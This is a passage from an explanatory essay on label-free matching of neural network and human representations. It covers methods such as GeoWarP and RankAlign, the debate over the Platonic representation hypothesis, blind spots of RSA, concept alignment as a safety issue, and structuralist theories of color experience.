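GeoWarP's success depends strongly on how similar the two structures are. Across combinations of vision networks, language models and caption collections, centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity, explained 73% of the variation in FOSCTTM, while neighbor overlap explained 40%. CKA explained 69% across 14 kinds of data from fields such as medicine and chemistry. In one exception, two measurements of single cells had a CKA of 0.96 but did not match well, with an average FOSCTTM of 0.22 and large differences between runs. CKA also requires known pairs, so someone who has none can't use it to predict whether a match is likely to work.

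Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, made matching more reliable by using a collection of networks. Their method, ConsensusAlign, runs all the vision networks on the same pictures, joins each picture's states into one list and compresses that list to 768 numbers. It does the same for the language models and the texts. It then searches for one map between the two pooled spaces, from which it derives a map for each pair of networks. The researchers know which states belong to the same picture and which belong to the same text, but not which picture goes with which text.

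They used the same 21 combinations of networks as Schnaus and colleagues, ran each method five times, and counted a result as a failure if its FOSCTTM was above 0.05:

| Method | FOSCTTM | Failures (of 105) | Zero-shot accuracy, ten picture sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.478 | 105 | 3.2% |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, then Wasserstein-Procrustes | 0.467 | 103 | 3.3% |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.230 | 102 | 6.2% |
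| GeoWarP | 0.146 | 68 | 10.9% |
| ConsensusAlign | 0.010 | 0 | 19.6% |
| Orthogonal map fitted to 41,391 true pairs | 0.004 | 0 | 24.7% |

Pooling made the structures more similar. The pooled spaces had a CKA of 0.73, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for single pairs of networks. The map from the pooled collection also helped to explain why GeoWarP failed on some pairs. In 44 of the 48 failed runs that were still clearly better than chance, this map scored higher on the pair's own objective than the map GeoWarP had found, so the search had missed a better-fitting map. The same was true of only 2 of the 17 runs near chance, while in the other 15 GeoWarP's incorrect map fitted better.

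Pooling didn't solve this second problem for radiology images or molecules. An orthogonal map fitted to true pairs reached 0.15 for radiology images and their captions and 0.056 for molecules and their descriptions, but both label-free methods stayed near 0.5. The wrong maps these methods found scored better on the objective than the maps fitted to true pairs. Two networks can therefore have a usable alignment even when a different one matches their relational structure better.

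The collection's result also doesn't mean that each network would match by itself. ConsensusAlign connects each network to its pool with a map fitted to known items, which is a labeled comparison. A network with an unusual arrangement can be matched using structure from the others. That is useful for building an image search but a drawback when looking for hidden divergence in one particular network.

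Yin and colleagues also suggest a partial way to recognize a good match without pairs, which is to check whether other combinations of networks lead to the same matches. On 161 maps, of which 124 had failed, this check would rank a successful map above a failed one about 97% of the time, compared with 87% for the objective. However, no fixed threshold worked everywhere. One that separated good and bad maps between English and Chinese wrongly flagged 13 of 20 successful maps as bad on another collection of pictures.

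### Ranks in place of distances

Gromov-Wasserstein matching penalizes two networks that put the pairs in the same order but express the similarities in different numbers. Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan (2026), in *RankAlign*, therefore replace each similarity with its rank among all the similarities in the same network. They prove that if both networks put all pairs of classes in the same order, without ties, the correct pairing of three or more classes is the only one with the best score. (The condition about ties also rules out symmetries.)

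Their experiments use this ranking together with information about the order of each class's neighbors. They matched classes from CIFAR-100, as in the 2025 paper, with the same solver for both methods:

| Number of classes | Correct with raw similarities | Correct with ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77% | 98% |
| 70 | 42% | 91% |
| 100 | 15% | 79% |

The vision network in these results was CLIP, which learned from captions, so the table is good evidence that ranks help, but not that networks without any shared training can be matched this accurately. The researchers had also sorted the pictures into classes beforehand.

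### Training that leads to a shared structure

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) argue that what a network learns to treat as similar matters more than size alone. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give two related inputs similar embeddings while keeping the embeddings as a whole spread out. The inputs can be two captions of the same scene, which Balestriero and LeCun call good views, or two partly hidden versions of one caption, which are bad views because they share its wording as well as its subject. A network trained on bad views can use part of its embedding for wording, which has no counterpart in a photograph.

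In an idealized world, networks trained separately on good views provably learn the same embedding up to a rotation. The proof assumes that the networks treat the same scenes as related and that the best solution is unique apart from rotation. Next-word prediction, the usual training for language models, uses bad views because it relates the beginning of a document to its continuation.

In experiments with the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, a text network trained on good views reached a neighbor overlap of 0.109 after 21.6 million samples. A network trained on the same texts by next-word prediction needed 900 million samples, about 42 times as many, to reach 0.111. With more training, a good-view network with 109 million parameters reached 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, reached 0.154. The good-view network was also easier to match to a vision network without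 paired data. On ImageNet-100, the true class was among the first five choices 64% of the time, compared with at most 56% for the language models Schnaus and colleagues tested.

The theorem doesn't determine which rotation connects two networks. In the idealized case, each embedding is spread equally in all directions, so rotating it doesn't change its averages or correlations. This is another form of symmetry, and the right rotation can be found only from finer features of the embedding's shape. Good views also carry some visual information. A text network trained on two captions of one photograph isn't given the photograph, but the pairing shows that both captions describe the same one.

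### How much do networks converge?

Koepke and colleagues doubt that neighbor overlap among 1,024 pictures shows convergence. Two networks may share a neighbor only because so small a set contains nothing closer. In a larger set, the nearest neighbor of a car photo might be a car photographed from the same angle in a vision network, but a caption about the same model of car in a language model. When the researchers searched for neighbors among 15 million items, overlap between vision and language fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Overlap between networks of the same kind stayed stable, as did overlap between vision and language when the list of neighbors grew with the set, to 1% of all items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share coarse structure but not a common representation, which fits what GeoWarP recovers.

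Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why larger networks can seem more alike. Measures such as CKA rise by chance when networks have many units relative to the number of items. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of items between networks, repeated the whole procedure, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

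With this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues infer that networks converge on which items are neighbors but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and consider it a refinement of the Platonic representation hypothesis.

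Koepke and colleagues reply that the ten nearest of 1,024 items still reflect broad categories, so this "local" agreement is really coarse. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the comparison changed two things at once, because CKA covers the whole structure and also depends on exact similarities. The paper uses a measure that also covers the whole structure, but connects all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two networks share, regardless of length. This agreement still generally increased with capability after the correction. The trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to agree, and the same happened for nearest neighbors when their distances had to agree.

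If You and colleagues are right, more capable networks increasingly agree on which items are related, but much less on how far apart they are. Methods that compare raw distances would then miss much of what the networks share, which may partly explain why ranks helped. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, describe the dispute as being about standards. They order the criteria for agreement from lenient to strict and find that the Platonic hypothesis claims agreement near the strict end, while its evidence, neighbor overlap, is near the lenient end.

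In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues reassessed where in the networks the agreement arises, in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*. On the Wikipedia pictures, the agreement appeared mainly in later layers but never peaked in the last one. The highest overlap between a vision network and a language model was 0.143, while two vision networks reached 0.538. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120.

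They also found that the link with capability depends on the captions. Koepke and colleagues had reported that it weakens for newer language models. Herbst and colleagues found the same with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, where the correlation was 0.46. With detailed, human-written captions from the DOCCI collection, it was 0.66. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened these captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Capability in mathematics showed no significant link, perhaps because it depends less on knowledge about visible things.

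Neighbor overlap doesn't measure how well networks can match a picture to its caption. On COCO and DOCCI, some pairs of separately trained vision and language networks had an overlap above 0.3, higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text networks. Yet CLIP is far better at finding the right caption.

Networks that agree may still have learned something shallower than a common picture of the world. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four language models. Words on related topics clustered reliably in three of them, but true synonyms that look different clustered reliably in only one. The paper suggests that the models may share statistics about which words occur together. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that, without an account of what fixes a representation's content, alignment could be a spurious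 correlation. Shared statistics could explain GeoWarP's results, but spurious correlation is an unlikely explanation, because it wouldn't let a map fitted to unrelated pictures and captions sort new pictures into the right classes.

### Captions and people's judgments

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people also wrote the captions in COCO and DOCCI. A vision network that matches a language model therefore also matches, at least coarsely, how people describe scenes. This is some evidence of agreement with people, notable because most of the vision networks in these studies learned without captions.

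But this result seems to conflict with the results for object concepts. Takahashi and colleagues found that networks trained on images alone matched people's odd-one-out choices no better than chance, even by category. The difference could come from the newer networks, from using tens of thousands of pictures instead of one per object, or from matching clusters before single items. It could also come from the human data, because describing a scene is a different task from choosing the odd one out. Researchers could find out by matching the same vision network with captions and with odd-one-out choices, using the same method.

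Until then, we can't assume that the network easiest to match with captions is also the one that arranges things most as people do. When people write captions, they often leave out what any viewer could see and mention what seems relevant to the reader. In the study of soaps, rocks and squishy toys, even people's own descriptions produced few exact matches with their arrangement of the pictures. A vision network could match captions perfectly and still differ from people in how similarly it represents the things described.

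## Which divergences the match reveals and which it misses

Whether a test would expose such a difference depends on what kind it is. The table compares three tests on five kinds of divergence between a network and a person. Its entries are for accurate measurements and a search that always finds the best match, so the last column is too optimistic in practice.

| Divergence | Naming test | RSA | Label-free matching |
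|---|---|---|---|
| Large rearrangement | Passes | Usually low, with no clue to the reason | Fits well and shows which item went where, unless the rearrangement is a symmetry |
| Two near neighbors exchanged | Passes | Almost unchanged | Shows the exchange, but only if there is very little noise |
| A dimension collapsed | Passes if no name depends on it | High if the dimension is minor | Can't separate items that differ only in that dimension, and may fail for other items too |
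| Fine distinctions missing | Passes if the names are broad | Often high | Near chance for single items |
| Same geometry, used differently | Passes if it leaves out the affected behavior | Perfect | Perfect |

### Exchanged items

A large rearrangement can leave the RSA score high. In an invented example, a monkey's dissimilarities among the four hues are 10 between neighbors on the circle, except 12 between blue and red, and 20 between opposites. If every hue moves one step around the circle, the labeled correlation with the original is still 0.97. Takeda and colleagues note that such shifts can occur when a structure has a simple symmetrical shape, such as a circle. Label-free matching reveals the shift in this example because two pairings fit perfectly and neither matches every hue with itself.

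A swap between near neighbors, such as an apple and a pear, is harder to find because it barely changes the matrix. Researchers who already suspect a particular swap don't need to search all the pairings. They can measure the two items' distances to everything else repeatedly and check whether the original or the swapped pairing fits better. This check relies on labels, so label-free matching is more useful for suggesting candidate swaps than for confirming them.

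### Lost distinctions

Imagine photographs of a dog, a cat and a horse, each as a young animal and as an adult. In one system, the three kinds lie at 0, 4 and 12 along one dimension, and age moves an animal by 2 along another. A second system has lost the age dimension, so both dogs occupy the same point. It still names all three kinds correctly, and the RSA score is 0.99. Label-free matching pairs dogs with dogs, but it can't determine which dog is the young one, because exchanging two items at the same point changes no distance. Eight pairings fit equally well, and the matching rate averages 50%. (Asking the system which dog is older would also expose the loss.)

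If the lost dimension is major, as in red–green color blindness, the best match can be wrong even for items the loss barely affects.

Missing fine distinctions can hurt the match more than the correlation. The crude color system described earlier, whose matrix contained only two numbers, correlated at 0.96 with human ratings of six colors. But in that matrix the three blues are interchangeable, the three oranges are interchangeable, and the two groups can be swapped, so 3! × 3! × 2 = 72 ways of pairing the system's colors with the human ones fit equally well. Half of these pairings match the blues with the oranges, and on average a pairing gets one color in six right, which is chance level.

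A low matching rate could result from either a collapsed dimension or missing fine distinctions. The transport plan might show which, because a collapsed dimension produces confusions between items that differ in one property, while missing fine distinctions produce confusions throughout a category.

### The same states, used differently

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied simple networks in which an input *x* produces a hidden state *h* = *W*₁*x* and an output *y* = *W*₂*h*. The dissimilarity matrix of the hidden states depends only on *W*₁. Two networks with the same hidden states therefore have the same matrix, even though they can have different *W*₂ and compute different outputs.

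Two networks might represent photographs of mushrooms identically and name every species correctly, while one recommends eating the mushrooms that the other rejects. RSA and label-free matching would both give a perfect score. Asking for recommendations would expose the difference, but a researcher who asked only for species names would have no reason to suspect it.

### Why equal correlations go with unequal matches

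Kawakita and colleagues simulated matrices with equal correlations of about 0.7 and found that the matches ranged from almost perfect to chance level. They also cite a simulation in *Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience* in which two structures fail to match despite a correlation of 0.9. The Oizumi Lab's toolbox includes synthetic data that illustrate how the labeled and label-free methods differ.

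Errors that cancel out may help explain such results. Suppose one matrix for 93 colors is exact and the other adds an independent random error to every dissimilarity. For the correlation to fall to 0.7, the errors must vary about as much as the dissimilarities themselves. Even errors this large partly cancel when judging whether to swap two colors, because that judgment uses their distances to all 91 others.

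For two colors whose distances to the others are unrelated, the evidence against swapping them is about nine times its standard error, so the match will almost never confuse them. Similar shades are harder to tell apart. If their distances to the other colors typically differ by a fifth of the overall standard deviation, the evidence is only 1.3 times its standard error, and the match is correct about 91% of the time. Averaging nine such measurements would raise the ratio to about 4 and make an error very unlikely.

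The crude color system has much smaller errors overall, but it leaves out the same information every time. Averaging more measurements would therefore not help, and neither would adding more colors if the system treated them the same way. A correlation measures how large the disagreement is, but whether a match succeeds also depends on where the disagreement occurs.

### When equivalent systems fail to match

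The matching rate can be unstable, as it was in Takeda and colleagues' mouse data. In one visual area, VISl, the labeled correlation stayed close to 0.7 however the researchers divided the animals into groups, but the matching rate varied widely around its average of 47%. The same 32 mice could therefore look well matched or poorly matched in this area, depending on the division. A researcher who divided them only once might have mistaken this sampling variation for a real difference between the animals.

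Too few items can also block a match, as with Roads and Love's sets of ten concepts. Poor optimization is easier to rule out, because researchers can run more searches. Takeda and colleagues ran 100 for each match between mice, and Takahashi and colleagues ran 500 for each network. If searches were independent and each had a 1% chance of reaching the best plan, 100 searches would all miss it 37% of the time, and 500 would all miss it less than 1% of the time. These percentages are only a rough guide, because tuning ε makes some searches more promising than others. But a failure after 100 searches is weaker evidence of divergence than one after 500, especially with many items.

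The choice of layer matters too. Takahashi and colleagues used only the final layer of each network, but *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* found that agreement between a vision network and a language model peaked before the final layer, at layer 21 of one and layer 30 of the other. Networks trained only on images might also match people better at an earlier layer, but we can't tell from the final-layer results.

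The last of these choices is the measure of distance. The activity pattern (1, 1) is closer to (1, 2) than to (4, 4) by straight-line distance, but closer to (4, 4) by angle, because (1, 1) and (4, 4) point in the same direction. A researcher who used one measure for the network and the other for people could create a mismatch between identical patterns.

This danger arises only when the two measures order the pairs differently. The best match maximizes the sum of the products of matched dissimilarities, which is largest when both lists have the same order. If one measure compresses long distances but preserves their order, no wrong one-to-one match can score higher than the correct one, at least without noise. Takahashi and colleagues used dot products for people and cosine distances for networks. These would order pairs differently if the points in the human embedding lay at very different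 distances from the origin, but the researchers fitted the embedding with a penalty that kept those distances close to 1.

### Same outputs from different geometry

All the failures so far come from the measurement, but two networks can also do the same job with states that really are arranged differently. In Braun and colleagues' networks, we can stretch one hidden dimension tenfold and divide the output weights applied to it by ten. Every output stays the same, but items are now ten times as far apart along that dimension. In a network that had learned a hierarchy of items, the researchers could even arrange the hidden states in the shape of an elephant without changing any output.

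*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, by Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), shows that a much milder change can have a similar effect. Four units respond to directions on a circle, each most strongly to its own preferred direction, with the preferred directions 90 degrees apart. We test them with four stimuli, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the preferred directions coincide with the stimuli, each stimulus activates one unit, and any two states are 1.41 apart. If we turn all the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two units. Neighboring stimuli share one of these units, so their states are only 1 apart, while the states for opposite stimuli remain 1.41 apart.

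A simple readout can recover the direction exactly from either version. Yet all 24 pairings between them fit equally badly, because one matrix contains no differences to match, and on average they pair only one stimulus in four with itself. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that continued training can make such codes drift, so even a single network's matrix may change while its performance stays the same. They add that the choice of test stimuli can hide or exaggerate the effect.

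Akarsh Kumar and colleagued argued in 2025 that such differences in internal organization could matter in practice. They compared networks that produce the same picture, some evolved through an open-ended search and others trained by gradient descent, the usual method. The trained networks were far more disorganized inside, a condition the researchers call "fractured entangled representation". They suspect that it makes large models worse at generalizing and at learning new things.

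A failed match between such networks correctly shows that their internal states are arranged differently, but it becomes a false alarm if the researcher concludes that the networks will behave differently. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth make a similar point when they call the dependence "either a bug or a feature". Their two codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. If horizontal and vertical had a special meaning, the position of the preferred directions could affect performance.

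Braun and colleagues' results are also somewhat reassuring, because some of the equivalent arrangements tolerate errors in the weights better than others. Suppose an output weight is off by 0.01. With an activation of 1, the output is off by 0.01, but after the tenfold stretch the activation is 10 and the output is off by 0.1. Networks that tolerate such weight errors have much less freedom in how they arrange their states, and the arrangement has to reflect the task. Requiring a network to generalize well or tolerate noisy inputs doesn't impose this limit. Braun and colleagues derived these results for linear networks and found the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear ones.

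If brains and trained networks both have to tolerate imprecise connections, we have some reason to expect similar arrangements when they perform the same task. But this reason isn't conclusive even for the linear networks, because two criteria can each determine the similarity matrix completely and still produce different matrices. When Braun and colleagues minimized the size of the hidden states and output weights, the similarities reflected only the hierarchy the network had learned. When they minimized the size of all the weights, the similarities also reflected how alike the inputs were.

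### Features that barely affect the distances

A good match can also miss a divergence in features that contribute very little to the distances. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy and one hard. It reported both perfectly on new examples, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in activity and the hard one only about 5%.

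A simplified version with two yes-or-no features shows what this does to a comparison. These are the squared distances between items in three networks:

| The items differ in | Both tasks | Easy task only | Hard task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hard feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The easy feature | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Both features | 11 | 1 | 1 |

The network that performs both tasks has a correlation of nearly 1 with the network that uses only the easy feature, and −0.42 with the one that uses only the hard feature. RSA would suggest that the two-task network hardly represents the hard feature, although it uses that feature without error.

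*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in trained networks. Some networks that had learned only hard tasks even resembled each other less than they resembled networks that had learned only easy ones. Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a complicated feature in several ways that produce different distances. The paper lists Dujmović and colleagues' work among earlier evidence that RSA may not reflect what a system computes, but the two problems differ. The birds and bicycles misled RSA because of the choice of items, whereas here one feature obscures the other.

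Label-free matching uses the same distances, so it has both problems. With perfect data, it would reveal that the easy-only network can't separate items that differ only in the hard feature. With realistic noise, it might mismatch those items even when both networks represent the hard feature. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing items that share the easy feature, so that the distances between them depend on the hard one, but this requires knowing or guessing which features matter.

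Lampinen and colleagues say that researchers can still infer much from representations. Their most extreme example of the limits is homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with data that remain encrypted throughout. Someone who looked only at the patterns of encrypted data would find little trace of the calculation. The example shows that a system can compute something without the arrangement of its states revealing it, though nothing suggests that brains or ordinary networks obscure their computations this way.

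### Testing a model against people

To find out whether a model has a hidden divergence from people, a researcher can first measure how well people match people, using repeated random splits of the participants like those in the 93-color study. The researcher then matches the model with human groups of the same size, processed in the same way. If two human groups match on 50% of the items and the model matches either of them on 10%, limited human data alone can't explain the gap. Matching separately trained copies of the model with each other would show how much of the gap comes from chance differences between training runs.

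The human rate is not a strict upper limit on what a good model should achieve. Lampinen and colleagues warn that people may represent an important feature in incompatible ways, which lowers their agreement. A model could then reach the human level while missing that feature entirely. We also need a lower reference point. Kawakita and colleagues (2024) argue that correlations between people and language models mean little unless compared with simple alternatives, such as color-space distances. For a network, an untrained copy serves the same purpose.

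The next step is to plant a divergence and see whether the method finds it. Reordering the rows and columns of a finished matrix is too easy a test, because the search does not depend on their order. Apart from the effect of random starting points, it would find the same plan with different labels. The test therefore adds nothing to the split-group control. If 51% of the colors match themselves between two human groups, the search will also match about 51% of them correctly after any reordering.

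A more demanding test changes the network. To exchange red and green, we could swap the two colors in every image before it enters the network, then retrain only the last layer so that the network still names the colors correctly. We would compare this network with people or with a separately trained network, since comparing it with its own unaltered copy would again be too easy. Other altered networks could exchange two, ten or forty items, shrink one dimension by a known amount, or lose the distinctions within a category. Testing them would show the smallest divergence that the method can detect with a given amount of data. Without that figure, we can't tell how small a divergence a good match rules out.

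The person who analyzes the data should not know which networks have been altered. If a coin toss decides whether to alter each of ten networks, an analyst who only guesses has about one chance in a thousand of classifying them all correctly. Similar checks already exist for labeled comparisons. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes extensive simulations, based on deep networks and models of the measurement process, in which the researchers could check their statistical methods against a known answer.

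The analyst also has to choose the layer, the distance measure and the final plan without using labels. The simplest way is to fix the layer and distance measure in advance and keep the plan with the lowest mismatch. Anyone who tries several layers has to correct for choosing among them, as Gröger and colleagues did.

Comparing the result with random pairings tests only whether it beats guessing. To test whether it depends on fine structure, we could keep the categories in the model's matrix but shuffle the dissimilarities within each category and, separately, those between each pair of categories. Running the full search on many such shuffled matrices would show how well a model can match people through categories alone.

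Even a successful test would show only how the states are arranged. Lampinen and colleagues, like several neuroscientists and philosophers, use a stricter criterion. They say a pattern of activity represents something if we can reliably read that information from it and if changing the pattern changes behavior in the expected way. Suppose the match suggests that a model's state for apples plays the role of people's state for pears. We could swap the model's apple and pear states partway through the network and see which answers change. If the similarity ratings and other judgments change as the match predicts, the model uses those states. If nothing changes, the distances between states in that layer may be a by-product.

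We could investigate the two mushroom networks with identical geometry in the same way. Swapping the states of an edible and a poisonous mushroom would reverse the recommendations in both networks, but in opposite directions. However, this test works mainly on models, because researchers can change a model's states precisely but mostly have to rely on ratings and recordings for people.

### Concept alignment and AI safety

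Some researchers consider hidden differences in concepts a safety problem. Sunayana Rane and colleagues argued in 2023 that concept alignment is a prerequisite for value alignment, meaning a system must represent a situation as a person does before it can learn what the person values in it. Using inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers goals from behavior, they showed that ignoring differences in concepts can lead a system to make systematic errors about values. They proposed inferring a person's concepts and values together.

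For example, a system might observe someone collecting edible mushrooms and leaving poisonous ones. If it has lost the dimension that separates the two, it would record only that the person sometimes picks a mushroom and sometimes doesn't, and may infer that they have no strong preference. It could correctly label every object as a mushroom and still serve a poisonous one.

There is some evidence that agreement with human representations has practical benefits. Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths compared 491 vision models in 2023 and found that those most closely aligned with people handled misleading pictures and unfamiliar kinds of images better. But the models that learned best from a few examples included some with very low alignment and some with very high alignment. They concluded that alignment with people is often sufficient for such abilities but not necessary. Their results concern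 reliability in vision tasks, not whether a system pursues the right goals.

A high matching rate is therefore limited evidence of safety. A model could match people on nearly every item and still lack the distinction that matters, because that distinction may be a hard feature that contributes little to the distances. Even a system that represents edible and poisonous mushrooms exactly as people do has the knowledge it needs to poison someone as well as to protect them.

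## What a structural match shows about experience and meaning

We can swap a network's internal states and see which of its answers change, but no such test shows what red looks like to another person. What a match contributes to Locke's question depends on how structure and experience are connected. There are three possible claims, and each draws different conclusions from the same result:

| Having the same structure is ... | If two structures match | If they don't match |
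|---|---|---|
| necessary for having the same experiences | The experiences may still differ | The experiences differ |
| sufficient for having the same experiences | The experiences are the same | The experiences may still be the same |
| all there is to having the same experiences | The experiences are the same | The experiences differ |

Kawakita and colleagues (2025) say that a structural match is necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They also "conjecture" that two people whose structures don't map onto each other exactly must have different experiences. The conjecture adds nothing logically, because if the same experiences always come with the same structure, then different structures always mean different experiences. Any doubt about the conjecture is therefore also a doubt that a match is necessary.

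### Same experiences, different ratings

The conjecture is plausible for the true structure of people's experiences. If every color looks the same to two people, each pair of colors should also look as similar to one person as to the other. But researchers have only ratings, which can differ even when the experiences are the same.

Suppose two people see light red, dark red, light green and dark green in exactly the same way, but one pays more attention to hue and the other to lightness. They might give these ratings:

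| The two colors differ in | Rating by the person who attends to hue | Rating by the person who attends to lightness |
|---|---|---|
| Lightness only | 1 | 2 |
| Hue only | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

Four pairings made without labels fit these ratings perfectly, but each gives at least two colors the wrong partner. One pairs each person's dark red with the other's light green. Someone who took this result at face value would conclude that the two people's experiences are rearranged, when the people differ only in what they attend to.

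Language could have a similar effect. Taniguchi and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Russian speakers, who have separate everyday words for light and dark blue, told such shades apart faster than English speakers did. A mismatch between the two groups would correctly indicate a difference in experience if the words change how the shades look, but it would be a false alarm if they affect only people's judgments. In a later study, brain activity showed language-related differences about a tenth of a second after the color appeared, which suggests an effect on early vision, though such an effect doesn't necessarily change what people experience.

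Noise is the most common cause of mismatches. Two groups with typical color vision matched on only about half of the 93 colors, and nobody concludes that they experience the other half differently.

*Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) states the general condition for trusting reports. If a structure in the brain mirrors the structure of experience, that structure must also shape people's reports and be preserved in them. Ratings that depend on attention or vocabulary may not meet this condition.

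Researchers can check a mismatch with several kinds of measurement. In *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, Kob (2023) suggests using reaction times, which leave less room for deliberate strategies. In one task, people took longer to detect a car among houses than a face among houses, which suggests that cars and houses look more alike than faces and houses do. But each method has a weakness. In discrimination tests, for example, people may be able to tell two shades apart without experiencing the difference. A mismatch that appears in ratings, reaction times and discrimination tests is better evidence of different experiences than one that appears only in ratings.

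### Experience as a place in a structure

Structuralism about experience is the view that an experience's relations to other experiences make it what it is. On this view, orange looks the way it does because of its position between red and yellow and its distances from all other colors, and there is no further fact about how it looks.

The idea is also useful as a method, even for people who reject it as a theory of experience, because the method assumes only that experience has a structure that brain activity should reflect. *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness* (Fink, Kob and Lyre, 2021) proposes that brain activity can be the basis of a kind of experience only if it preserves the structure of that experience. Kob explains that in their example, a scanner study of color, researchers could tell colors apart from activity in the primary visual cortex, V1. However,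 the activity patterns followed the order of the color circle in another visual area, V4, but not in V1. By this criterion, V4 is a candidate for the basis of color experience and V1 is not.

*Neurophenomenal structuralism* (Lyre, 2022) defends the full theory and compares the structure of experience to an elastic web, in which moving one knot can shift all the others. The theory therefore predicts that people with red–green color blindness experience every color, including yellow and blue, differently from other people.

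A structural mismatch alone doesn't establish much about which experiences differ. If matching structure is necessary for matching experience, and the distance between red and green differs between two people, then at least one of these colors looks different to them. This implies nothing about blue unless the distances to blue also differ. People who are color-blind in only one eye could compare a blue seen through each eye, but a structuralist could reply that both blues belong to the same structure of relations.

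Lyre's view also makes it harder to infer from a structural match that two experiences are the same. As people age, they stop hearing the highest tones. According to Lyre, a tone that once sounded merely high may then sound very high, because it is now near the top of what the person can hear. Yet the distances among the remaining tones could be unchanged, just as removing the last of four tones at 0, 1, 2 and 3 leaves the distances among the other three the same. For a strict structuralist, a match on part of the structure is therefore not enough, and even a set of 93 colors covers only part of the structure of color experience.

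In 2021, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Hayato Saigo approached structuralism through the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) explain that, by this lemma, an object's relations to all other objects characterize it completely, apart from differences that no relation captures.

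In a table of distances between colors, a color's list of distances is enough to identify it. Suppose crimson and scarlet have the same distance to every color in the table. Scarlet's distance to itself is zero, so crimson's distance to scarlet must also be zero, and the table doesn't distinguish them.

But this works only if we know which color each distance refers to. Otherwise, we can't tell the darkest of three evenly spaced grays from the lightest. So the lemma doesn't guarantee that we can find one person's red among another person's experiences. It also can't show that experiences have no features beyond their relations, because it applies only to what we have already described by relations.

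Hendren and colleagues, who work on integrated information theory, prefer a different kind of structure. The theory identifies an experience with a pattern of causes and effects inside the system that has it. On their view, redness has an internal structure, even though people can't break it down by introspection. This structure would explain why red looks closer to orange than to blue. Similarity ratings then provide clues to what an experience is like, but don't define it. For color, the proposal is still mostly a plan. The researchers call a color's internal structure a "placeholder" and suggest using similarity ratings to help find it.

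### Same structure, different colors

The philosopher Keith Allen objects to the conclusion that people who share a color structure see the same colors. The magazine's introduction to the essay explains that if one person sees red differently from another, they may also see every other color differently, while the overall structure stays the same.

When a melody changes key, every note changes but the intervals between the notes stay the same. Colors could change in the same way even if color experience isn't symmetrical, as with the swapped cone pigments.

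A structuralist would reply that the comparison already assumes what Allen needs to prove. We can tell that a melody has moved to a new key because notes have pitches, which we can check against a tuning fork. If experiences consist entirely of relations, they have nothing that corresponds to pitch, and moving all of them together changes nothing. Lyre admits this reply doesn't refute someone who insists experiences have a nature beyond their relations. Lyre says an inversion "cannot be ruled out" as a bare metaphysical possibility.

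Allen takes the hypothesis behind the color study to be that people with the same overall structure have identical experiences. Some news coverage encouraged this reading, and *New Scientist* called the study the strongest evidence yet that people share the same subjective experiences of color. But Kawakita and colleagues explicitly deny that a structural match is sufficient for identical experience, so Allen's objection applies more to structuralism and the news coverage than to their stated conclusion.

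Both sides use language models to warn that a match in ratings is not enough by itself to show humanlike experience. GPT-4's color ratings closely matched people's, but Kawakita and colleagues do not claim that language models are conscious or have experiences like ours, which they would have to do if the match were sufficient.

This rules out only the simplest version of the claim that a match is sufficient. Lyre's theory is about what a conscious state is like, not about which states are conscious. A structuralist can therefore say that two conscious beings with the same structure have the same experiences, while a model with the same structure may have none. To apply the theory to GPT-4, we would first need to know whether it is conscious, and the match doesn't help answer that.

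### Can any set of things have the same structure?

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic objection. Bertrand Russell had argued that science reveals the structure of the physical world but not what the things in it are like in themselves. Newman replied that if we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we know almost nothing about it.

We can declare that a cup and a lake are 1 apart, the lake and a Tuesday 2 apart, and the cup and the Tuesday 3 apart. These three things now have exactly the same structure as the grays at 0, 1 and 3. Mathematically, a relation is just a list of which things go together, and we can write any list we like. Any three things therefore have some relation with this structure, so learning that there is one tells us only that there are at least three things.

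Specifying the kind of relation doesn't help much if we leave its meaning open. Lyre points out that an order written with the symbol ">" could equally mean "greater than", "older than" or "more jealous than".

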